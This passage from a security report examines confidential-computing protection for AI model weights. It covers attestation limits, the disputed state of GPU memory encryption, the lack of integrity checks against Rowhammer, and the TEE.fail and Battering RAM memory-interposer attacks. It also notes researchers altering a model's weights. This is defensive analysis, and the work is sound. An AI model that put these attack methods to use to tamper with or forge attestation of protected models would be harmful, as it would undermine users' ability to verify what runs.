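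The signature therefore covers the software at launch but not anything it computes later. The report remains valid even if a glitch later makes the processor skip an instruction or multiply incorrectly. Attestation covers the weights only if the launch measurement includes them or the measured software checks their hash or signature when it loads them.

Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 encrypts and authenticates data moving between the CPU and GPU but leaves the GPU's own memory unprotected, and that the next generation, Blackwell, introduces memory encryption. *C8s* (2026) also describes GPU memory as encrypted in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) contradicts both, reporting that both generations hold the weights unencrypted in memory, behind access controls, because encrypting every read would be too slow. The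 disagreement is hard to settle from outside Nvidia. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, says that the company's lack of transparency makes it difficult to judge whether the design meets its goals.

For fault attacks, it matters more whether the GPU checks its memory for changes. None of these papers describes an authentication tag on each block of GPU memory. Access controls don't prevent Rowhammer, and encryption alone doesn't reveal a flipped bit. Confidential mode would therefore not detect a Rowhammer bit flip unless Nvidia's hardware has an integrity check that these papers don't mention.

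Two physical attacks from 2025 also weakened trust in attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both TEE.fail and Battering RAM use a device placed between a server's main memory and its slot. TEE.fail records encrypted data on its way to memory. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses refer to one place in memory, which also lets the attacker extract secrets.

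These attacks matter to remote users because an attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a false report that a model runs in protected hardware. *πCreds* concludes that this "completely invalidates" the guarantee. Manufacturers don't promise to resist physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as a trade-off that let them protect terabytes of memory at very low overhead. Fixing the weakness would require new encryption circuits in the processor, which *TEE Anchor* considered unrealistic to wait for as of 2026.

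The attacker has to open the server, so the attack matters little to a customer who already trusts the data centre's staff and physical security. It is a serious problem for a customer who wants protection from the provider, because the provider has the machine. Confidential computing is a stronger defence against compromised software and components. It is meant to stop other devices in the server from reading or changing a protected program's memory. Eclypsium's researchers used that kind of access to alter a model's weights.
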